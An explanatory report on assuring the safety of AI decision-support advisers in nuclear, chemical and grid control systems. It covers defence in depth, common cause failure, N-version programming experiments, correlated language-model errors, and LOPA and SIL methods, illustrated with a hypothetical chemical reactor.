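# Safety Assurance for AI Decision Support in Safety-Critical Control Systems

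## Control systems, protection systems and AI advisers

Nuclear reactors, chemical plants, aircraft and power grids use digital control systems to keep dangerous physical processes within set limits. Separate protection systems act when control fails. Plant owners, software companies and laboratories are now adding AI systems that advise the people in charge about which setting to change, what may have caused an alarm, and what other plants did when the same kind of pump failed. Safety assurance means showing, with evidence, that a plant, aircraft or grid is acceptably safe to operate, and it has to cover these AI advisers too.

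In this report, an AI adviser gives operators information or recommendations but does not itself act on the plant. It can still cause physical harm, for reasons that depend on how these plants work.

### Running a hazardous process

In a hypothetical chemical reactor, a liquid feed flows into a closed vessel and reacts, giving off heat. Water in a jacket around the vessel carries the heat away and holds the mixture at 150 °C. The hotter the mixture, the faster it reacts and gives off heat. If the water removes heat too slowly, the mixture warms and the reaction speeds up further. In the worst case, the pressure bursts the vessel.

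A sensor measures the temperature. A controller, which is a small computer, compares the reading with the target and works out a correction, and an actuator, here the motor on the cooling-water valve, carries it out. Many controllers use a rule called PID (proportional, integral, derivative), which adds together three terms: one for the present error, one for the error accumulated so far and one for how fast the error is changing. The sensor, controller and actuator are part of the control system, the equipment that keeps the process at its intended values in normal operation. The operator watches from a control room, chooses the targets and deals with whatever the controllers cannot. The operator and the control system together manage the plant state, which consists of the temperatures, flows and valve positions of the process and the settings that determine them.

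The protection system is separate equipment with its own sensor, logic and valve. Its only function is to bring the plant to a safe state when a limit is crossed. In the example, an alarm at 165 °C signals that the operator needs to act. At 180 °C an automatic trip stops the feed, whatever the operator or the controller is doing. Chemicals already in the vessel may keep reacting, so a relief device can vent the vessel before the pressure bursts it.

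To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the temperature in this reactor rises by at most 1 °C a minute, although a real runaway accelerates. From 150 °C, the mixture takes at least 15 minutes to reach the alarm temperature and at least another 15 to reach the trip temperature. The operator has the time between the alarm and the trip to find the problem and correct it. The reactor also has an AI adviser, which recommends feed and cooling settings during normal running and suggests causes when an alarm sounds.

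### Hazards, failures and assurance

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a runaway reaction in the vessel. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Nuclear engineers often express risk as three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) takes these questions from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A safety function is an action that must succeed to prevent or limit a specified hazard. One example is stopping the feed when the temperature reaches 180 °C.

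Safety functions can fail randomly or systematically. If a trip valve sticks because its seat has corroded, the failure is random. Engineers can estimate from records how often such parts wear out, and a new valve fixes the problem. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or data that was present from the start, such as a trip temperature entered as 280 °C instead of 180 °C. The mistake defeats the trip every time, even if the hardware is replaced with an identical unit, and it can be repeated in several safeguards.

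Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic. The safety consultancy Adelard studied AI for the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the British nuclear regulator, in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026). Adelard writes that a trained model also fails systematically in principle, but nobody can list the inputs that will make it fail, so in practice it is easier to treat the failures as if they were random and speak of error rates. This is a compromise, because a model's error rate depends on the mix of inputs it meets, whereas a corroding valve's failure rate carries over reasonably well to the next valve of the same type in the same service. An adviser that names the right cause for 98 alarms in 100 during ordinary running may do much worse in a rare upset, when the operator most needs it.

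Assurance means building justified confidence in a system and recording the grounds for it. Adelard describes two parts to this work for computer-based systems in British nuclear plants. The builder shows that every stage of development followed good practice, and independent assessors then examine the finished system. AI weakens both parts because good practice for training models is still unsettled and assessors can do little with a trained model except test it from the outside. Certification is narrower than assurance and consists of formal confirmation by an authority or independent body that a system meets a named standard. A system can have a strong assurance argument without being certified, and any certificate it does hold may be irrelevant to its intended use.

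### Four levels of autonomy

How hard an AI system is to justify depends a good deal on what it is allowed to do. Adelard distinguishes four levels of autonomy. The right-hand column shows what each level means for the example reactor.

| Level | What the AI system does | At the example reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Supplies facts or insight; the operator interprets them | Finds the cooling-pump manual, or plots the water flow over the last six hours |
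| Advice | Suggests an action or a reading of events; the operator must actively accept any action | Recommends a lower feed rate, or names a blocked filter as the likely cause of the alarm |
| Limited control | Takes simple actions within fixed bounds; the operator can intervene or veto | Adjusts the cooling valve within a narrow range |
| Full autonomy | Plans and carries out sequences of actions across several connected systems, with little oversight | Starts up, runs and shuts down the reactor |

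An AI adviser works at the levels of information and advice. The distinction matters mainly because advice is harder to check. An operator who doubts a reported flow can usually read another gauge, but the soundness of advice depends on reasons that the operator may have no way to inspect. Information can also mislead by omission. An adviser's summary of the night's log can be true in every sentence and still leave out that a technician half-closed a cooling valve at four in the morning. Adelard therefore considers it fairly easy to understand a tool that only fetches documents well enough for a justification, but much less easy if the tool processes or summarises them.

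Limited control is in one respect easier to assure than free-form advice, even though it involves more autonomy and Adelard says that the problems of the lower levels normally carry over to the higher ones. If a system's only output is the position of one valve, engineers can list the ways it can be wrong (too far open, too far closed, oscillating) and bound them with a mechanical stop. They cannot make a comparable list for everything a text-writing adviser might recommend. Full autonomy has the same problem on a larger scale, and Adelard expects it to remain confined to uses with no safety significance, or to places where external constraints bound what the system can do, as with a robot in an enclosed space.

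The levels can overlap. One model may perform functions at several levels, and an AI adviser has something close to control if the operator accepts its recommendations without reading them, even if it is specified as advisory.

### Why online advice belongs to the control loop

Adelard groups information and advice under the heading "No action". Andreas Bye, of the Halden research project in Norway, instead bases his distinction on the control loop. He defines it as "the functions that directly influence the plant state in real time" and counts the human operators as part of it.

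Bye works outward from simple PID-type controllers, such as one that holds the level of a tank. At an NRC conference in 2024, a speaker from the chemical industry described a machine-learning agent that controlled a tank level where a PID controller would not do, and that worked perfectly once trained. Bye thinks such an agent could be acceptable in a nuclear plant if it has few inputs and a limited output, so that engineers can test it across its intended use, and if back-up safety systems deal with the consequences of any failure. The next layer is the safety loop, which handles emergency shutdown. The nuclear industry has been sceptical of even ordinary digital equipment in that loop, and Bye does not think it is ready for AI methods. The full loop adds the control room, with its alarms, displays, procedures and people.

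Once the operators are considered part of the control loop, so is anything they use to make decisions in real time. If the adviser at the example reactor recommends 10 per cent less cooling to save energy and the operator accepts, the adviser's output affects the cooling valve through the operator. The valve closes a little, just as it would if a controller had sent the signal.

Advice can also affect safety by delaying the action that is needed. Suppose the alarm sounds at 165 °C and the adviser suggests a faulty temperature sensor, which is plausible. The operator sends a technician to check the sensor, which takes 12 minutes. The sensor turns out to be fine and the fault is in the cooling pump, but as little as three minutes now remain before the trip. Nobody has moved a valve on the adviser's recommendation, but checking the sensor has used up much of the operator's time. Whether operators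 would follow such a suggestion depends on how much they rely on advice, but the fact that they could is enough to put the adviser in the loop. Adelard similarly notes that an AI component that cannot trip a system may still inform users who can affect safety.

Bye places offline work, such as planning maintenance, designing modifications and searching old event reports for lessons, outside the loop. The users are mostly engineers, who have time to look up the original report, ask a colleague, or leave the question until next week if they get a doubtful answer. Bye sees no regulatory concern in using AI to search and sort operating experience, because in his view it only makes the results more useful. That seems slightly too generous. He points out that maintenance can leave hidden faults in a plant, and an engineer could also leave one after missing a precedent that the search tool did not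 return.

The boundary can also move without anyone changing the software. Bye gives the example of a tool that searches operating experience. Engineers use it offline at first, then someone connects it to an advisory system in the control room, or to a remote centre whose experts can adjust the process live. Bye argues that the tool then needs the same treatment as any other advisory system in the loop. At the example reactor, asking the model what has caused high temperature in similar vessels is harmless research when nothing is wrong. If an operator asks when the temperature is 165 °C and rising, the answer becomes operating advice, and the operator has perhaps 15 minutes to question it.

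A tool's level of autonomy is separate from whether it is inside the control loop. A document search has the lowest level of autonomy wherever people use it, but it may be inside or outside the loop, depending on who is searching and how soon they will act.

### Predictive models and large language models

These advisers use two broad kinds of AI. A narrow predictive model learns from past measurements to produce one specific output, such as a temperature ten minutes ahead or the probability that a pump will fail this month. A large language model (LLM) learns from vast amounts of text and generates text in reply to what a user types. LLMs are also machine learning, though Bye and many others in the industry use "machine learning" to mean only the narrow kind.

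The forecasting tools described in ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) are typical narrow models. ERCOT, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, operates the grid that carries 90 per cent of the state's electric load. Its tools forecast how much charge the grid's batteries will hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. The forecasts extend two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. Each forecast is the average of several models' outputs. Anyone can compare a forecast with the actual value once the forecast time arrives.

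Bye thinks regulators will have to treat narrow models and LLMs differently. Engineers can to some extent verify that a narrow model gives the same output for the same input, so in many ways it behaves like ordinary software. LLMs can hallucinate, producing plausible but false statements. Bye says an AI engineer may be pleased with 94 per cent correct answers, whereas nuclear process control works with failure rates of around one in a million.

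Repeatability provides less assurance than this suggests, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Adelard also warns that trained models of all kinds may behave erratically between the points where they have been tested. Bye's other idea, confinement, is probably the more important difference. A forecaster takes a fixed set of measurements and returns a number, which software can check against physical limits, whereas an LLM takes any question and can return any text. Adelard believes developers cannot in general eliminate hallucination in LLMs, so the surrounding system has to detect and correct it.

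Security agencies are similarly cautious. Nine government bodies from seven countries signed *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance led by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its Australian counterpart ("operational technology" means the computers that run physical plant). The dangers it lists include process models that drift over time and bypasses of safety processes. Marcus Fowler, head of the security company Darktrace Federal, reads the guidance as a warning against LLM-first approaches to safety decisions, according to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*.

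### What plants use in late 2026

LLMs have spread quickly in American nuclear plants, almost entirely outside the control loop. In August 2026, after a six-month pilot, Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, for the US fleet. NIVA answers questions from regulations and technical reports and searches past operating experience by meaning as well as by keyword, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an *IEEE Spectrum* account that operators of most of the country's 94 reactors have accepted an offer of AI tools this year, and that the language models from Atomic Canyon and its competitor Nuclearn report to humans and "don't go anywhere near power plant operations."

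That may not last. Atomic Canyon is developing a troubleshooting assistant, with a pilot planned for late 2026. The Electric Power Research Institute presentation *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026) lists "decision support" among the project's objectives. A troubleshooting assistant for engineers can stay offline, but if a shift crew consults it during a disturbance, it has made the move that Bye describes. Argonne National Laboratory has already tested a diagnostic tool of this type, in which an LLM explains faults and answers operators' questions. Enlit's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* reports that the tool identified a faulty sensor at a test facility for sodium-cooled reactor components and explained the problem to the operators. This shows that the idea can work, but one faulty sensor is too little evidence to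 estimate how often the tool would be wrong.

Chemical producers use AI closer to the live process, though much of the evidence comes from companies describing their own products. Evonik, a German chemicals group, reported in November 2026 that AI helps its Oxeno business save energy in plants where operators must constantly choose temperatures and column settings. The example adviser makes recommendations about the same sort of choices. A system from the company ControlRooms learns the normal pattern across thousands of process variables and flags departures before conventional alarms sound, according to the September 2026 announcement in Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*. Honeywell, a large supplier of control systems, describes its product for the plastics producer Borouge International in stronger terms. Hydrocarbon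 Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) covers the product's launch, but is not evidence that the control room runs without its operators.

Power grid operators already use narrow AI models, but mostly do not yet use LLMs for advice. By August 2025, ERCOT was using its forecasting tools and developing another tool to detect errors in market prices. It listed recommending emergency actions, such as cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid, only as a potential use of LLMs. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* describes eGridGPT, which a US national laboratory is building to give grid operators guidance in real time. It includes an AI tool for interpreting alarms.

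Some projects automate reactor control instead of advising operators. Patel (2026) reports in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* that engineers at Purdue University have adjusted a research reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, a first for the United States. In February, POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct* (2026) reported that Idaho National Laboratory and the chip company NVIDIA plan to demonstrate an autonomous reactor driven by AI, under the name PROMETHEUS.

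## Defence in depth and failures that defeat several layers at once

Plant owners can try out AI advisers partly because other equipment can stop a bad recommendation from causing an accident. If the operator of the example reactor accepts a cooling setting that is too low, the reactor still has its alarm, trip and relief device. Engineers call this defence in depth, meaning successive layers of protection arranged so that no single failure leads to harm. It depends on the layers failing separately, and an adviser that feeds information to several of them can make them fail together.

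### The five levels

The nuclear industry's standard description of defence in depth comes from the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), often cited as INSAG-10, describes five levels, each of which takes effect when the one before it fails. INSAG still uses the scheme, and applied it to small modular reactors in the IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024). The right-hand column gives rough equivalents for the example reactor.

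| Level | What it does in a nuclear plant | At the example reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prevention | Keeps failures rare through cautious design, sound construction, maintenance and training | A cooling jacket with capacity to spare; regular pump maintenance |
| 2. Control of abnormal operation | Detects a deviation and brings the plant back to normal | The temperature controller; the alarm at 165 °C and the operator's response |
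| 3. Control of accidents foreseen in the design | Starts safety systems that protect the reactor core and confine radioactive material | The trip at 180 °C; the relief device |
| 4. Control of severe accidents | Staff use whatever equipment still works to stop the accident growing | A tank that catches vented chemicals; water sprays |
| 5. Emergency response off the site | Authorities shelter or evacuate people and control food supplies | Warnings to neighbours; the public fire service |

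Suppose a cooling pump starts to fail, which good maintenance should have prevented. As the temperature rises, the controller opens the water valve further. If that is not enough, an alarm alerts the operator. If the operator misreads the alarm, the trip stops the feed. If the trip valve sticks, the relief device vents the vessel, and after that the site can only limit the damage. Process engineers usually count the alarm, the trip and the relief device as separate layers, so their lists are longer than INSAG's.

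INSAG prioritises prevention because a plant generally performs worse, and less predictably, once it has left its normal conditions. It also says that having several layers does not justify running the plant while one is missing. So even a very good new adviser would not justify leaving the example reactor's trip out of service for a month.

### What makes a layer count

When layers are independent, no single layer has to be nearly perfect. INSAG points out that each can have a moderate reliability target, which engineers can check against records of past failures. If the layers are few or depend on one another, the targets become so strict that the records contain hardly any failures to learn from. The Sizewell B nuclear plant in England had a target of one failure in 10,000 demands for its main software-based protection system. According to Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling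 software design diversity*, the British regulator accepted one in 1,000, and a later study found the reactor's risk still tolerable at that rate.

Physical and electrical separation keeps one fire, flood or power surge from reaching two layers. Engineers put each layer's equipment in a different room and give it its own cables and power supply. Functional independence means a layer needs nothing from the others to do its job. A trip that takes its temperature reading from the controller's memory lacks this independence, even if the two computers are in different buildings.

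Diversity means doing the same job in different ways, for example by measuring pressure as well as temperature, so that a mistake in one design is not repeated in the other. Four identical trip computers protect well against a random fault in one of them, but they are not diverse, so a mistyped trip temperature in their shared settings defeats all four.

### The arithmetic of common cause failure

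The typing mistake produces a common cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent safeguards fail. Even a small share of such failures greatly raises the chance that all the safeguards fail together. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a safeguard does not work when the plant needs it. If two trip channels, either of which can stop the feed, each have a PFD of 0.01 and fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

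Now suppose that 5 per cent of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables the other channel too. Engineers often call this fraction β. For a channel PFD of p, the chance that both fail is roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The shared part is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The independent part is 0.0095², or about 0.00009. The total is about 0.0006, six times the first answer, and the shared cause accounts for about 85 per cent of it. Adding a third channel of the same kind only reduces the total to about 0.0005, whereas simple multiplication would give 0.000001.

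For software, β is larger and harder to estimate. Wyman and Johnson, in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, note that common-mode hardware failures are often spread out in time. A technician who finds one corroded valve can check the others before they stick. Identical programs give no such warning, because an input that causes one to fail causes all of them to fail at the same moment.

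### Knight and Leveson's experiment

An obvious remedy is to have separate teams write different programs for the same task and let the programs vote. The Airbus A310 used this method, called N-version programming, in the 1980s, with two different programs controlling its slats and flaps. The expected benefit depended on the assumption that programs written independently also fail independently.

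*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption statistically. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, each program ran on the same million random inputs, and the researchers compared its answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

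Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99 per cent of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the expected number of such inputs at about 127 if the programs had failed independently. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

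Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but computer rounding makes it go wrong in borderline cases. Others forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to the difficulty of the problem rather than to the specification. They later found that even unrelated mistakes could produce failures on the same inputs.

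Theorists explained that programs can fail together even when their programmers have no contact, because some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Suppose two programs each fail on 1 demand in 100, but all the failures fall in the hardest tenth of demands, where each program fails 1 time in 10. If failures within that tenth are independent, both programs fail together on 1 in 100 of those demands, which is 1 in 1,000 of all demands. If failures were independent across all demands, the rate would be 1 in 10,000.

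Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students objected that the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment had worked too casually, and said that their own experiments had given different results. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had not tested whether programs fail independently. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had tested this with 20 other programs and had also rejected independence. On this narrow point, Knight and Leveson were plainly right.

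They never said that the method was useless. In their reply, they give an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for voting groups of three, which is about 17 times better. If the programs had failed independently, the groups' rate would have been roughly 0.000001. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, suggests that the interceptor problem may be close to a worst case, because its logic hides many internal errors and then exposes them on the same inputs. In later experiments, the average gain from a group of three ranged from about 4 times to 13 times or more, and it was greater where better development had left fewer shared faults.

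Bishop also found that the specification was a major source of shared faults. In one German experiment, specification faults made up 12 of the 104 faults found in total, but 10 of the 18 that survived acceptance testing. Testing had removed most of the coding errors but few of the specification faults.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The agents came from several companies and wrote in three programming languages, and 48 of their programs passed the acceptance tests. The programs failed together on 429 inputs, against 115 expected. Many had made the same geometrical mistake, and changing the agent or the language did not remove the overlap. Majority voting in groups of three cut the mean number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues regard as strong evidence for the method.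 That seems too favourable, because more than half of the 387 comes from one program, which failed 10,469 times and which any two sound programs could outvote. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

Testing the finished programs for longer cannot establish whether they fail independently. Two independent programs that each fail once in 100,000 runs would fail together once in ten billion runs. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

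### How engineers check a design for shared failures

Since engineers cannot measure well how much the layers' failures overlap, they can assume the worst case and check which layers still work. Preckshot set out such a method for the NRC in 1994, in *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*. He distinguishes four "echelons" of instrumentation: the control system, the reactor trip, the equipment that starts emergency cooling and similar functions, and the displays and manual controls that operators use.

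1. The analyst divides the equipment into blocks. A block is the smallest part whose internal failures will not spread to other equipment, such as one computer or one network. Two programs on the same computer normally belong to one block, because Preckshot does not trust an operating system to keep them apart.
2. The analyst decides which blocks count as identical. Blocks can differ in basic design (analogue or digital), equipment, physical function, the people who built them, the signals they measure and their software. A different programming language counts for little. Different brands may also contain the same chips.
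3. The analyst assumes that all copies of one block fail at once and give the most harmful outputs that are credible. There is no need to say what went wrong inside or how likely it was.
4. The analyst traces the bad signals through the rest of the system, where the other blocks respond correctly to whatever they receive.
5. The analyst combines this failure with each upset and accident in the plant's safety analysis, and checks whether the remaining equipment keeps radiation doses within the limits. For upsets that the plant expects to meet in its lifetime, the criterion is a tenth of the limit.
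6. The analyst repeats the exercise for every other set of identical blocks. The designers then close each gap with something diverse, or justify leaving it open.

If the designers of the example reactor had saved money by having the controller, the alarm and the trip share one temperature sensor, this analysis would quickly reveal the mistake. If the sensor stuck at 150 °C while the mixture warmed, the controller would do nothing, the alarm would not sound and the trip would not act, leaving only the relief device. Preckshot's remedy would be a trip based on a different kind of signal, such as high pressure.

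The operator can also serve as the diverse safeguard, but only if the displays and controls the operator needs still work despite the assumed failure. The operator must also have enough information, and enough time to analyse, decide and act, with some to spare for noticing and correcting a likely mistake. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) contains its current policy on such failures in digital equipment.

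### How an adviser couples layers

Preckshot's question also applies to an AI adviser: if all its outputs were wrong in the most harmful credible way, what defences would be left? He required analysts to consider that a faulty monitoring system might lead operators to take the plant outside its safety limits. They had to show that the protection system would compensate, or explain why the error was not credible or would do no damage. An adviser passes this test if its failure does not affect the protection system or the operator's other sources of information. Several ordinary design choices can undermine this independence.

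A single sensor fault can mislead both the controller and the adviser if the adviser takes its data from the control system's existing sensors, which are the cheapest source. If the controller's sensor sticks at 150 °C, the adviser also receives a steady temperature and reports no problem. The operator then seems to have two pieces of evidence, but both come from the same broken sensor. The trip's separate sensor would reveal the fault, but only if somebody compares the readings.

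Sending the trip system's reading to the adviser requires a connection, which creates a second problem. Advisers tend to be more useful the more data they can read, so owners have a reason to link equipment that used to be separate. Preckshot warns that software faults can spread between physically separate computers when one sends data that the other cannot handle, or fails to send data that the other is waiting for. He therefore wants data to flow in one direction only, and protection software to keep working whatever happens on the network. A link that only carries readings out of the trip system can meet both conditions. A link that also lets the adviser query the trip computer fails the first, because data then flows both ways.

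The same model may also work at several levels. INSAG includes operator aids among the measures at level 1 and diagnostic tools at level 2, and it calls the operators' role vital at level 4. One language model could plan the pump maintenance, diagnose the alarm and suggest what to do after the trip fails. If the model is wrong about how the mixture behaves above 170 °C, the error can appear in all three tasks. Bye asks whether AI will bring common cause failures "that we don't think about now", and worries that operators will have to deal with false assumptions made in AI-assisted design. A model that serves a whole fleet can repeat one error at every site, perhaps on the day of an update.

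Buying a second model from another company may help less than the owner expects. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information links them. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models gave 84.3 per cent correct answers, while the best single model managed 90.5. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting did not reliably select the correct answer. Confidence is a poor guide too. In a small exploratory comparison, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that when models from different companies shared a wrong answer, their confidence in it was often high. These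 were exam-style questions, so the figures do not carry over to alarms in a chemical plant. Even so, anyone who counts two language models as independent should have to show that they are.

The most serious coupling may arise through the operator. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, describe operators who fail to react to a danger because the computer raised no alarm. If the crew of the example reactor relies on the adviser to interpret the alarm at 165 °C, an error in the adviser is also an error in the crew's response. The plant's safety analysis may still list that response as a separate safeguard, but it no longer meets Preckshot's conditions for one, because the adviser's error has damaged the information the crew acts on.

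### The case for a second opinion

An adviser can still be useful when the safety its owner may claim for it is limited. In an invented example, an operator working alone misses the cause of 1 upset in 10, and so does the adviser. If they judge independently, and the operator recognises the right answer whenever either of them finds it, the pair misses only 1 in 100. If the operator accepts half of the adviser's wrong answers without question, the pair misses 5.5 in 100, which is still just over half the operator's miss rate alone. The rate returns to 1 in 10 only if the operator follows the adviser blindly.

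The calculation assumes that upsets that are hard for the operator are no harder than usual for the adviser, which is doubtful for rare events that are new to both. However, Bishop describes theoretical work showing that if two developers find different cases hard, their programs can fail together less often than independence predicts. The same could be true of an operator and an adviser, because a tired person and a model that tracks two hundred measurements may well have different weaknesses.

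The adviser is most likely to help if it uses evidence that the operator's main display does not. At the example reactor, it could estimate the rate at which heat leaves the vessel from the jacket water's flow rate and temperature rise. If that rate increases while the main sensor stays at 150 °C, the sensor is suspect. The Argonne tool that identified a faulty sensor did a similar job. A language model that only rephrases the alarm list gives the operator no new evidence to check the alarms against.

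Bye suggests a similar role for AI that filters alarms, to supplement the operators' own analysis. He also notes that where conventional systems run in parallel with the AI, the safety claim can rest on them instead. For the example reactor, this means the trip and the relief device must be good enough even if the adviser is wrong and the operator believes it.

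## Independent protection layers and how their risk reduction is counted

Chemical companies usually use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to judge whether a plant has enough protection. The method estimates how often an accident would get past every safeguard and compares that frequency with a target. For the example reactor, it can show whether the trip and the relief device are good enough when the operator believes wrong advice, and how much extra protection the plant needs if bad advice can itself start an upset.

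### The calculation step by step

The Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), developed LOPA in the 1990s with Dow and other companies. British fuel depots took it up after December 2005, when petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield depot and the vapour exploded. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, describes the method from experience of reviewing the depots' studies for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British workplace safety regulator. For the example reactor, the steps are:

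1. The analyst picks one accident with one outcome, such as the vessel bursting after the mixture overheats.
2. The analyst lists the events that could start it, called initiating events, and estimates how many times a year each one happens. A failure of the cooling pump is an example.
3. For each initiating event, the analyst lists the safeguards that qualify as independent protection layers. Such a layer can stop the accident sequence whatever caused it and whatever the other safeguards do.
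4. The analyst multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the PFD of each layer.
5. The analyst adds up the results for all the initiating events and compares the total with the target. If the total is too high, the owner adds a layer or improves one, and the analyst repeats the calculation.

For a single initiating event, the formula in Jahanian (2025), *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, amounts to

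F = f × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ

where f is how often the initiating event happens and F is how often the accident happens. Engineers also say that a layer with a PFD of 0.1 reduces the risk by a factor of 10.

Some analysts leave out the addition in step 5. Chambers illustrates the effect with an invented but typical fuel depot. The depot takes 50 deliveries a year, and someone connects a ship to the wrong tank once in 200 deliveries, or 0.25 times a year. Two other human errors are equally frequent, and a level gauge and a valve fail less often. After allowing for the existing safeguards and the weather, the worst single cause leads to 6 explosions in a million years, and all five together lead to 22. The target is 0.1 in a million years, because an explosion could harm people outside the site. An automatic trip designed for the worst cause alone would need a PFD of 0.017, but one designed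 for all five would need a PFD of 0.0046, which is nearly four times as much risk reduction. An analyst who leaves an AI adviser off the list of causes would also underestimate the risk reduction needed.

### What qualifies as a layer

A safeguard must be effective, independent and auditable to count as an independent protection layer. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) explains how HSE applies these tests to people as well as equipment.

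An effective layer can stop the accident without help from any other layer. An operator serving as a layer must be able to detect the problem, work out what to do and do it. Chambers finds that companies often claim credit for detection alone. The layer must also act soon enough. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a 2026 paper on the Large Hadron Collider, points out that a reliable and independent barrier is useless if it responds after the damage is irreversible. At the example reactor, the operator may have only 15 minutes between the alarm and the trip, so an adviser that takes ten minutes to reach the right answer may be no help.

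An independent protection layer has no failure in common with the initiating event or with another layer. At Chambers's fuel depot, the high-level alarm is credited with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 when someone has connected the wrong tank, but it gets no credit when the level gauge sticks, because the alarm takes its reading from that gauge. The safety consultancy Primatech warns that the same safeguard can qualify as an independent layer in one scenario and not in another, and that mistakes about this are common.

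HSE gives no credit for an operator's response as a protection layer if the operator relies on the control system's sensor and alarm display, acts through the same final equipment as another layer, or has other demands on their time. Anyone claiming credit for the alarm at the example reactor must therefore give it its own sensor, and give the operator a way to restore cooling or stop the feed without using the trip valve.

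An auditable layer has documents and test records that show it works. *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals*, a paper from a 2014 AIChE conference, reports that companies often ignore auditability until someone has to audit the layer. For an AI adviser, the records would have to identify the model version, because an update can make earlier test results irrelevant.

### Safety integrity levels

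When LOPA shows that a plant needs another automatic safety function, the gap between the total and the target gives the PFD that the function must achieve. Engineers then convert the PFD into a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades of required reliability. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety equipment, sets these ranges:

| SIL | PFD | Risk reduction factor |
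|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A PFD on the boundary between two levels belongs to the less strict one, so 0.01 is SIL 1. A trip designed only for the worst cause at the fuel depot would be SIL 1, but the depot needs SIL 2.

The ranges apply to functions the plant needs no more than about once a year. For functions it needs more often, the standard uses dangerous failures per hour. Jahanian notes that a higher SIL also demands stricter engineering, operation and maintenance. An adviser that names the right cause for 99 of 100 test alarms has therefore not reached any SIL, even though its error rate looks like a PFD of 0.01.

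### The credit limits in IEC 61511

The process industries have their own version of the standard, IEC 61511, which limits how much risk reduction an owner may claim for equipment that does not meet it. *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means* (Derbyshire, 2016) explains the limits for the ordinary control system. An analyst may credit a layer in that system with reducing the risk by a factor of 10 at most, so its claimed PFD cannot be lower than 0.1. The analyst may count two such layers, or only one if a control system failure started the accident sequence.

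The standard also sets a minimum for the dangerous failure rate that an analyst may assume for the control system. According to Chambers, this minimum is one failure in 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 a year. It applies even if the owner's controllers have run without failure for five years.

HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* sets a similar limit for alarms. The owner may claim that an alarm and the operator's response together reduce the risk by a factor of up to 10. If the owner claims more, the whole arrangement, including the operator, counts as a protection system and must meet IEC 61511. HSE's guidance on control systems gives 0.1 as the typical chance that an operator fails to act correctly in a well-designed system, and 0.01 as the best that exceptional care can achieve.

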